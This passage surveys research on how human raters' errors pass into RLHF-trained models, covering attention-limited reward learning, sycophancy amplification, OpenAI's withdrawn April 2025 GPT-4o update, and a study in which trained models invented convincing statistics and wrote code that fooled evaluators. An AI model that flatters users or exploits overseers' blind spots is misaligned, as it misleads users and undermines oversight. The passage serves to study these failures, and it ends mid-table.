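People may accept as their own a choice they did not make. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 raters to choose between two AI replies and then explain their choice. Four times for each rater, the explanation page presented the rejected reply as the chosen one. The raters missed 91% of these 200 swaps. One rater praised a rejected reply as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors.

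The experiment gives developers a reason to distrust raters' explanations, but it is weaker evidence against their choices. The raters could no longer see the two replies side by side, so they had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. Some gave reasons that fitted their original choice even though they reported nothing wrong, which suggests the choice had a basis.

Raters' standards can also drift in one direction. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves. New AI-generated ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second wave than earlier ones had in the first. But the score for an unchanged human-written idea rose by 0.44 points over the same period, so the apparent improvement came from raters becoming more generous.

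Participants in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) often revised their ratings of AI answers after acting on them, especially for accuracy and relevance. Perhaps they wanted accurate advice all along but could not tell at first whether they had received it.

### Differences that raters miss

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analyses this last problem mathematically. A rater may have a clear and stable preference for true answers over false ones, but miss an error in a fluent answer because it would take too long to check. Xing's model of her choice is

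log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (true reward of A − true reward of B)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so zero means an even split. The true reward is the value the rater would give an answer after considering everything relevant. The default covers influences such as the order of the answers or a familiar format. Attention is never negative and can differ from pair to pair. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the default is zero and attention is 1 for every pair.

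Suppose the default is zero and one answer contains a serious error that is hard to spot. The true difference is 3 but attention is only 0.1, so the log-odds are 0.3 and 57% of raters choose the better answer. If two answers differ by only 0.3 and attention is 1, the result is also 57%. A reward model fitted to these choices would estimate a small difference in both cases. Merker and colleagues' robot likewise couldn't distinguish a teacher who was indifferent to the laptop from one who hadn't thought about it.

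The equation is an assumption. Xing bases it on an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of information against the effort of getting it, but does not fully derive it from that theory.

Unequal attention can produce the wrong ranking even if most raters are right about every pair. In Xing's example, three answers have true rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Suppose they are answers to the woman's question about how to sleep better. B and C follow the same outline, so C's bad advice is obvious when the two are side by side. A has a different structure, which makes it harder to compare with either. The table uses one of the attention levels at which Xing reports a wrong ranking.

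| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Raters who choose the better answer | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

If raters compare each pair 100 times, A wins about 120 comparisons in total, B wins 128 and C wins 52. When every pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their total wins. It gives B a score of 1.11, A 0.98 and C 0. Although most raters prefer A to B, B comes first because raters can see so easily that B is better than C.

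### What comparisons cannot reveal

Xing also proves that a single score per answer can fit the data exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of compared answers. The condition is necessary because the differences between scores always cancel around a loop: (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − A) = 0. In the example, the log-odds sum to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, so no scores can fit exactly. The majorities give a consistent ranking, since they favour A over B, B over C and A over C, but no set of scores can match their sizes.

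If attention is the same for every pair and the defaults are zero, the condition holds and the fitted scores have the right order. But the condition can also hold when the scores are wrong, for example if raters always favour confident answers, whether or not those answers are correct. This preference acts like a bonus added to each confident answer, so it cancels around every loop just as a real reward would. The reward model would fit the data perfectly and still score answers higher for being confident.

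A more flexible model would not solve this on its own, because the choices don't identify the true rewards. Xing proves that for any proposed rewards and any attention levels, there are defaults that reproduce the observed choices exactly. Even a ranking with C first would fit the table. If we know the defaults are zero, the majorities show which answer in each pair is better, but not by how much. Rewards of 10, 9.9 and 0 fit the same percentages as 2, 1 and 0, with different attention levels. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result that we can't separate values from errors using behaviour alone, with attention and defaults taking the place of the planner.

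Real comparison data show some of the pattern that Xing predicts. On Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two answers from different language models. After removing ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Loops that no set of scores could reproduce accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. Random voting noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% only about once in 125 times.

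The departure is small, and unequal attention is not the only possible cause. The votes come from many people and cover many kinds of question. If one model is better at coding and another at poetry, and different pairs of models received different mixes of questions, loops could appear even if every voter paid full attention. The evidence also weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). The data are some evidence against giving each model a single score, but they don't establish why a single score fails.

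### When more labels or a better noise model is enough

Statisticians have long had methods for dealing with unreliable raters. They can collect more labels, estimate each rater's reliability separately, or account for the effects of particular items. Whether these methods are enough depends on the kind of error.

Collecting more labels greatly reduces the effect of random mistakes. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, researchers repeatedly split the human ratings into random halves and compared the results. The reliability was 0.975 for answers with labelled adverts and 0.966 for those without, where 1 would be perfect. The average preferences were therefore highly reproducible, but errors that raters share are reproducible too. With enough raters, both halves of the data in Xing's example would put B first.

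For a single pair with no default, more labels also compensate for low attention unless attention is zero, but the number needed rises sharply as attention falls. Xing calculates that if the true difference is 1 and the acceptable risk of error is 5%, determining which answer is better takes at least four labels when attention is 1 and at least 325 when it is 0.1.

Richer models help when the error has a known structure. If some raters are more attentive than others, but each is equally attentive to every pair, a model with a separate reliability for each rater can correct for the difference. If raters favour whichever answer comes first, showing the answers in random order keeps that bias from favouring either one. If someone prefers A in 75% of contexts and B in the rest, Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A.

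These methods fail when the model has no information that distinguishes errors from preferences. Someone who rates a greeting 10, 50 and 100 gives it an average of 53, but that doesn't mean she finds it mediocre. Extra parameters also can't reveal from the votes alone whether an even split comes from two equally good answers or from a flaw that most raters missed. Developers would need more information, such as a check by someone with time to look for errors.

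Xing suggests recording how long raters take. In an existing dataset, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times contained information about the size of the difference, while single choices contained almost none. However, the participants knew what to look for, and everything they needed was on the screen. A rater who doesn't suspect that an answer contains a false claim has no reason to slow down, so her response time may not reveal that she missed it.

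## How training passes raters' errors to a model, and the remedies

Training can turn a slight preference in the ratings into a strong habit in the model. In the earlier example, a woman who had quarrelled with a colleague asked a chatbot for help. Answer A suggested how to raise the matter with the colleague, while answer B said she was completely right. Calm and stressed raters together chose B 55% of the time, so the reward model scored B 0.21 points higher. Suppose B is also wrong, because the colleague had made an honest mistake.

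Developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the first-stage model. The best policy under this objective reweights the answers that the first-stage model would have given:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / λ)

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the first-stage model gives answer y, and r(y) is the answer's score. If the first-stage model gives A and B equally often, the same ratings lead the trained model to give B 55% of the time when λ is 1, 89% when λ is 0.1 and 98.5% when λ is 0.05.

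Answer B is an example of *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with users or flattering them when they need correction.

### Do raters favour agreement?

Sharma and colleagues (2023) reported early evidence that raters favour answers that match the user's beliefs, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They analysed comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful models, and used features of the answers to predict which one people preferred. Their statistical model correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out comparisons, roughly the same accuracy as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Other things being equal, answers that matched the user's beliefs were somewhat more likely to win, but so were truthful answers.

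But agreement is often appropriate, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated cases by whether the user's claim was valid. They had a language model grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user. Its labels for inappropriate agreement matched human judgements in about 92% of 299 examples. The table compares preferred answers with rejected ones in three datasets. The gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more strongly with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less strongly.

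| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple claim that raters teach models to flatter. The overall gaps are small, and they are often largest where agreement is appropriate. But the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral and interpersonal claims, such as a user's misjudgment of a colleague, is a serious exception. A dataset full of valid claims could also teach a model that agreement is generally rewarded, even if raters had good reasons for rewarding it.

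Sycophancy also has sources other than raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an automated judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than a model whose judge had instructions to downplay them, though the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect. Across 14 models, inserting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points without further training.

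### When optimisation amplifies the preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a bias in the reward model worse. For any behaviour g that an answer may show,

average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, exp(r / λ)) / Z

The covariance and the average weight Z are both computed over the first-stage model's answers. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. If agreeing answers have larger weights exp(r/λ) on average than the others, the covariance is positive and training makes agreement more common. If the covariance is negative, training makes agreement less common.

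When g can only be 0 or 1, the formula becomes

change in the share of agreeing answers = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share before training, m₁ is the average weight of agreeing answers and m₀ is that of correcting ones. In the example with λ at 0.1, p is 0.5, m₁ is about 8.2, m₀ is 1 and Z is about 4.6. The share of B therefore rises by 39 points, from 50% to 89%. If the first-stage model had given B only 1% of the time, the same scores would have raised that to 7.6%. A model that is already confident in the right answer gives training less to amplify.

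When optimisation is weak, whether agreeing answers become more or less common depends only on whether they score higher on average than correcting answers. Strong optimisation gives more influence to the highest-scoring answers. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0, while nine in ten agreeing answers score −0.5 and the tenth scores 1.5. Agreeing answers then score 0.3 less on average. With weak optimisation (λ = 2), training reduces their share from 50% to 48%. With stronger optimisation (λ = 0.5), their share rises to 70% because of the few that score 1.5. A developer who checked only the average scores would have expected it to fall.

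Shapira and colleagues also trace the gap in average scores to the ratings. If the Bradley–Terry model describes raters correctly, agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when the log-odds of choosing them over correcting answers are positive on average. Agreeing answers can therefore score lower on average even if a majority of raters prefer them in most pairs. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs and 2% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds are −0.21.

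To find out how common such gaps are, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them all. The answers endorsing the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of questions. The researchers then sampled several answers to each question from a model and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of samples increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where endorsing the mistake scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

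Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes matter more when people rate answers to their own questions, and that using independent raters would reduce this effect. The high figure for Chatbot Arena, where voters do rate answers to their own questions, fits this conjecture, but the three datasets differ in many other ways.

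### The GPT-4o update

A version of this problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

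The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The later account fits the theory, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of the other changes.

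OpenAI's checks before the release also missed the problem. The new model did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to rely on the users' response. The trial measured thumbs ratings, preferences and usage, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had become too good at winning approval. OpenAI has since committed to testing for sycophancy and to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics are good.

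### Wrong answers that look right

Besides learning to say what raters like (sycophancy), a model might learn to exploit what they fail to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two tasks. In one, a model answered questions about a long story and argued for its answers, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge whether each answer was right. In the other, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to check each one. For the story task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because their evaluators tended to write only a few simple tests.

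| Set-up | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly made the answers more accurate. The trained story model invented convincing statistics and argued more consistently for wrong choices. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they had not become careless.

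Later work cast serious doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the stories short, leaving about 86–88% of examples without enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories, so they couldn't check whether an answer was right, and the model could earn more reward mainly by sounding convincing.

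Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the general reward, but used a newer model, supplied the full stories and had the model reason before answering. Training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little beyond guessing. Its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, however, so missing text alone doesn't explain the original result. They did not retest the other two set-ups or repeat the study with human evaluators.

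According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the limited information as realistic, because human raters often can't check everything either. That is true of some tasks, and the results are a warning about those. But the results are weak evidence that training misleads people when the reward model and the chatbot both have the facts they need.

### Penalising agreement and discounting suspect labels

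One remedy leaves the ratings alone and corrects the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a question is

penalty = λ × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative

In the example with λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.21, which equals B's advantage, so B's share returns to 50%, its level before training. Shapira and colleagues have not tested this minimal penalty, though they cite a 2024 study in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy.

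The method must detect both agreement and false beliefs, so whoever builds the detector decides which agreement counts as an error. That decision is fairly easy for a mistaken calculation but much harder for the quarrel, because the chatbot has heard only the woman's side. A strongly optimised model could also learn to endorse a belief indirectly, in ways the detector misses.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead reduce the influence of labels that look biased. A language model acting as judge estimates the probability D that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The label then gets its own value of β, the parameter for how reliably people choose the better option:

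β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β falls. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A label with a D of 0.3 therefore gets a β of 0.95, while one with a D of 0.5 gets 0.05.

Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct one. With β at 1 for every label, the biased answer scores 1.1 points higher. Lowering β equally for all four labels only widens that gap. But if β reflects how much each label is trusted, with 0.05 for the three biased labels and 0.95 for the fourth, the correct answer scores about 2.6 points higher.

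Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to trigger known biases. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, and the part of CogBias they used has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases. In a typical question, people read about a politically active woman and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Many choose feminist bank teller, which can't be more probable than bank teller. For each question, the researchers created three labels favouring the biased answer and one favouring the correct answer.

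| Model | Correct on CogBias | Correct on BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | 40.9% |
| Trained with β at 1 for every label | 1.8% | 9.9% |
| Trained with a separate β for each label | 67.6% | 49.2% |

The improvement over the untrained model on BRU was not statistically significant, because only 21 questions were available for testing. On CogBias, the method still reached 53.5% when biased labels outnumbered correct ones by five to one. It did not significantly lower scores on a separate test of truthfulness.

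These results depend heavily on the judge. For biases where the judge identified the more biased answer over 85% of the time, accuracy was more than 80 points higher than with ordinary training. For the four biases where it was right less than 55% of the time, accuracy was at most one point higher. The researchers also used 20 examples of each bias with known answers to correct the judge where it tended to get the direction wrong, and they chose θ and k by testing them against known answers.

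The researchers generated the biased labels themselves rather than collecting them from human raters, and every question had a correct answer for comparison. Developers have no such answer when they ask whether a reply is too supportive. If the judge wrongly distrusts three sensible raters and trusts a fourth who is mistaken, the same calculation lets the mistaken rater outweigh the other three.

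Horter and colleagues recognise the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-established experiments show that people choose less rationally. This defence works well for probability puzzles but less well for impatience, which their paper also lists among the biases that may distort preferences. If a judge treated the woman's choice of videos at eleven at night as impatience, it would discount that preference in favour of the one she expressed at noon, and so decide for her which of them reflects her values.

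### Learning a range of rewards

A developer could also postpone that decision. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) replaces the single score for each answer with a distribution of possible scores to account for *hidden context*. Hidden context is anything that affects the ratings but is missing from the training data, such as who the rater was or how the rater understood the task.

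In the quarrel example, a single score reduces the split between calm and stressed raters to a small lead for B, as if every rater slightly preferred B. A distribution with two peaks would show that raters disagree sharply. The developer could then collect more information or let the chatbot ask the user what kind of help she wants, instead of training it to prefer B.

The method does not need anyone to label the stressed raters as wrong, but it can't show why the raters disagree. Two peaks in the scores could come from stress, different values or two readings of the instructions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that datasets usually lack records of breaks, workload and the material raters saw earlier, which a developer would need to tell these causes apart. A distribution also doesn't reveal an error that nearly everyone makes, because the scores would cluster tightly around the wrong value.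 The developer still has to choose an answer, by taking the average, avoiding low scores or favouring one group.

### Changing how people rate

The remaining remedies try to improve the labels before training begins. In *Influencing humans to conform to preference models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) train raters to express their preferences in the way the model of the rater assumes, instead of changing that model. For example, if the model assumes that people compare the total reward of two sequences of actions, raters can learn to add up the rewards rather than judge by the final moment.

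Training raters makes sense when they know what they value but don't understand the question. It is riskier if the training changes what they value, because the labels would then fit the model well but reflect its designers' views. The designers decide what a proper answer looks like, and raters who reject that standard may appear to need more training.

More time and better tools help raters reach their own conclusions. In the story task, three to five people working without a time limit supplied the correct answers, whereas evaluators given three minutes misjudged over 40% of answers even before RLHF. Untimed judgements are too expensive to collect for every training example. Wen and colleagues list cheaper ways for language models to help, such as breaking a task into parts, writing tests for a program, criticising an answer or debating its merits. They point out that most studies of these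 methods have not tested whether the methods catch subtle, misleading errors.

Tests written by a model could well have exposed faulty programs that passed the students' simple tests, and the result of running a test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. There is no equivalent test for whether the woman needed sympathy or advice. A critic that pointed out only the flaws in answer B would steer raters towards A, so what the critic mentions partly determines which labels look like errors.

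In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, some of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue for studying human judgement at every stage. They observe that it affects how training data is chosen, how preferences are learned, and how models are audited and supervised at work. They identify five bottlenecks: biased and context-sensitive judgement, contested values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and too little expertise to check the work. A related workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, adds that researchers have rarely applied decades of findings about biased comparisons to the rating of open-ended text.

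The GPT-4o case supports the call to look beyond the ratings, because human judgement failed at several points. Users rewarded agreeable answers, users in the trial approved of the result, and managers gave that approval more weight than the testers' doubts. A better reward model would have addressed only the first of these failures. The institute's researchers and their co-authors have so far offered a research programme rather than a tested remedy.

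Their list also separates biased judgement from contested values, but a single label can involve both. If an experiment showed that raters choose answer B more often at the end of a long shift, developers would still have to decide whose judgement to trust, as with the stressed raters.

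## What language models know about human values and human error

To decide whose judgement to trust, developers need assumptions that they can't infer from behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved. People often state such assumptions in novels, advice columns and forum arguments, when they write about what someone really wanted and where they went wrong. Language models learn from an enormous amount of this text during *pretraining*, the first stage of training, by predicting the next word. Developers might therefore be able to get the missing assumptions from a model.

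The argument has four premises:

1. Human text contains usable assumptions about what people value and when they make mistakes.
2. A model trained on that text can state the assumptions when someone asks.
3. Its statements are accurate enough to rely on.
4. Developers can get a system to act on them.

Suppose a developer asks a model to explain the woman's late nights, and it gives a 70% probability that she values sleep more but gives in to the videos, 29% that she values the videos more, and 1% to stranger explanations, such as that she always does the opposite of what she wants. If all these explanations predict the same behaviour, watching her for another year won't change the percentages. The model favours one explanation because of the text it was trained on, and if that text is wrong, observing her won't correct the error.

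Text is most useful for ruling out the strange explanations, because hardly any writer would propose them. It is less useful for choosing between the other two. Some writers treat a late night as a lapse and others as a small freedom, and the woman herself has held both views. Text is also a selective record of how people behave. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, point out that editing removes mistakes from articles and books, which may give models a false impression of human behaviour.

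A model's statements about people can be accurate in two ways. The model may predict what people will choose, for example that the woman will watch videos at eleven. It may also judge what they would endorse, perhaps that she would welcome a reminder at noon. A system that can do both might still start another video instead of acting on that judgement.

### The dispute over GPT-4

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the writer Matthew Barnett argued that language models had already made part of the problem easier than earlier researchers expected. He was responding to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Barnett says MIRI's researchers had expected it to be difficult both to specify a function that rates outcomes roughly as people would and to make a system care about maximising it. He thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's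 best model, was probably on the way to an adequate function, meaning one about as good as human judgement.

Barnett claimed that MIRI had expected it to be hard to build a system that, like GPT-4, would give anyone who asked a reasonable verdict on an outcome. He did not claim that MIRI had expected AI systems to be unable to understand human values, since a system could understand them perfectly and still lie about them or say nothing. As evidence of what MIRI had expected, he quoted Soares's remark that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He also cited a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed Mickey Mouse's magic broom, which floods a room because Mickey told it to fill a cauldron, and called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. GPT-4, by contrast, generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said.

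In the discussion of Barnett's essay, Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never expected superintelligent systems to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was shaping what a system prefers, and that the complexity of human values mattered because a complex target is harder to get into a system's preferences than a simple one. Soares had similarly said that he expected an AI to learn what it needed about values by reading Wikipedia and watching people, "but the hard bit is in making it care".

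The participants then argued about whether GPT-4 makes the target simpler to specify. Human values may take a lot of information to describe, but "ask GPT what is good" is a very short instruction. One participant replied that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers" is just as short, and nobody thinks it would solve alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because a person on the phone would be slower than the system and would lack the context of its decision, while a language model could be part of the system and use the same information.

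Barnett has good evidence on the narrow question of specifying an objective. A model that answers questions about unfamiliar situations is far more useful than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's incomplete list of attributes. But a function about as good as human judgement also reproduces human mistakes, and a powerful optimiser would tend to select the outcomes the function overrates as a result. Barnett anticipated a demand for a higher standard. He answered that MIRI, in its early essays, had asked only for the judgements an ordinary person would make, which may be true but would not make the optimiser safer.

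By early 2026, some researchers had gone further than Barnett. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. He said pretraining on human data now produces something that "understands human values fairly innately". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that models inherit many humanlike motivations from pretraining. This claim is stronger because a motivation affects what a system does, not only what it can describe.

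Others quoted in the article were more cautious. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, said researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger thought the crucial problem would be overseeing systems smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expected many methods to stop working once systems became that capable. All three worries apply even if models understand human values, though they matter less if that understanding turns out to be poor.

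### Predicting what people choose

Liu and colleagues tested whether models could predict people's choices between gambles. A typical question offers $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. They used 9,831 such problems from an existing dataset, each answered by at least 15 people. They compared the models' predictions with what people chose and with the *expected-value* rule, which always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff. The table gives the correlations for models that reasoned step by step before answering.

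| | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People's actual choices | – | 0.48 |

When asked to predict people's choices, GPT-4o followed expected value almost perfectly, though people follow it only loosely. Its predictions still matched people's choices better than expected value alone, which has a correlation of 0.48 with those choices. GPT-4o's predictions were much closer to expected value than Llama-3-70B's were, but no closer to what people chose. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and fitted the human data better.

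Part of the gap could come from the format, since predicting one gamble or the other can't show that 60% of people would choose it. But the pattern was similar when the researchers asked for percentages. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities.

In a second test, the models inferred people's preferences from their choices. They compared 47 choices between sets of sweets, two choices at a time, and judged which was better evidence that the person liked a particular sweet. Someone who takes that one sweet when she could have had two others presumably likes it a lot. People had ranked the same choices in an earlier experiment, and GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with theirs. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, the correlation was 0.87.

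The people in the earlier experiment interpreted the choices almost exactly as a rational model would, with a correlation of 0.98 for the sweets. People apparently expect others to be more rational than they are, and the language models' inferences reflected the same assumption. An observer who assumed this would take the woman's late nights as evidence that she prefers videos. Comparing a language model's inferences with those of human judges therefore can't reveal this error, because the judges make it too.

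These results are limited evidence about values. Someone who prefers a guaranteed $5 to a 50% chance of $11 gives up 50 cents on average, but she may dislike risk, so a departure from expected value is not always a mistake. The models date from 2024, and the tasks were abstract. People write far more about staying up too late than about gambles with stated odds, so models may understand familiar lapses better.

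An obvious remedy is to train a model on what people do instead of what they write. Marcel Binz and colleagues did this with Centaur, described in *Nature* in 2025. They took Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, and trained it further on descriptions of psychology experiments and the participants' choices. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, the data contain over ten million decisions by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments, some on moral dilemmas. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* puts Centaur's accuracy at up to 64%. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than models psychologists designed for particular tasks, and it also worked on tasks with new cover stories and on some new kinds of task.

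Critics doubt that Centaur predicts choices from an understanding of the task. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and removed information it should have needed. One version left out the instructions. Another replaced them with an order to always choose the option labelled J. The most extreme version kept only the sequence of the participant's earlier choices.

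Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or replaced, and on two of the four when it was given only the earlier choices. It did best with the full text, so it was using some of the information about the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reaches a similar conclusion from other experiments. Much of Centaur's advantage came from patterns in each person's sequence of choices, and without that history it did worse than the psychologists' models on some tasks.

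The order to choose J is the least convincing of these tests. In the record that followed it, the participant often chose something else, so a good predictor might reasonably expect her to keep ignoring the order. Past choices are also a legitimate guide to future ones, but a system that relies on them will do badly where a person has no history, such as on the first night with a new kind of app. Liu and Ding say their results don't invalidate the general approach.

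Even if Centaur predicted every choice perfectly, it would not solve Christiano's goal inference problem, because nothing in its training data marks any choice as a mistake.

Looking inside a model such as Centaur for something like a person's planner would help researchers only if the model reached its predictions in the way people reach their decisions. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model has not passed severe tests and lacks the basic limits of human cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether matching people's behaviour shows that a model shares their mental mechanisms.

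### Judging what people would endorse

Moral dilemmas are closer to what a value learner needs, because they concern what someone should do. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people in four studies. An earlier version circulated in 2024 as *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*.

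The first study used 22 realistic dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models' answers were more altruistic than people's. When a moral rule conflicted with a better overall outcome, the models showed a stronger *omission bias*, a tendency to favour doing nothing over acting, than people did. The second study, with 474 people, found the same bias. It also found that most models, unlike people, leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the question was reversed. Both biases reappeared in the third study, which had 491 participants and used everyday dilemmas from the online forum Reddit.

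The two biases need different treatment, as a simple model of the answers illustrates. Let d be the model's support for having the woman lock the video app, o its bias towards doing nothing and b its bias towards "no":

log-odds of "yes" to "Should she lock the app?" = (d − o) − b

log-odds of "yes" to "Should she leave it unlocked?" = −(d − o) − b

If d is 0.5 and both biases are 1, the model answers "yes" 18% of the time when asked whether to lock the app and 38% of the time when asked whether to leave it unlocked, so it usually advises against both. A developer who asks both questions can remove the bias towards "no" by subtracting the second log-odds from the first and halving the result, which gives d − o, or −0.5. The omission bias remains and still turns support for the lock into advice against it.

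Omission bias is also less clearly an error. Many moral philosophers think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, so a preference for inaction could be part of someone's values. A developer needs a normative assumption to call it a bias, and the model was supposed to provide that assumption. Advice that reverses when the question is reworded is wrong by anyone's standard. But a user who asks only once won't see the reversal, and Maier warned in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that models' answers can seem compelling on the surface.

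In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without *fine-tuning*, the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that fine-tuning probably produced the biases. If so, the human text is not their main source. But developers can't easily avoid the problem by using a model without fine-tuning, because such a model continues whatever text it receives. A question about the woman's evening might get a doctor's reply or a teenager's, depending on how the question is worded.

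Models from the same company can also disagree sharply. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put two dilemmas to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini, 1,000 times each, and got very different answers from the two models. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the tram's path.

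| | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
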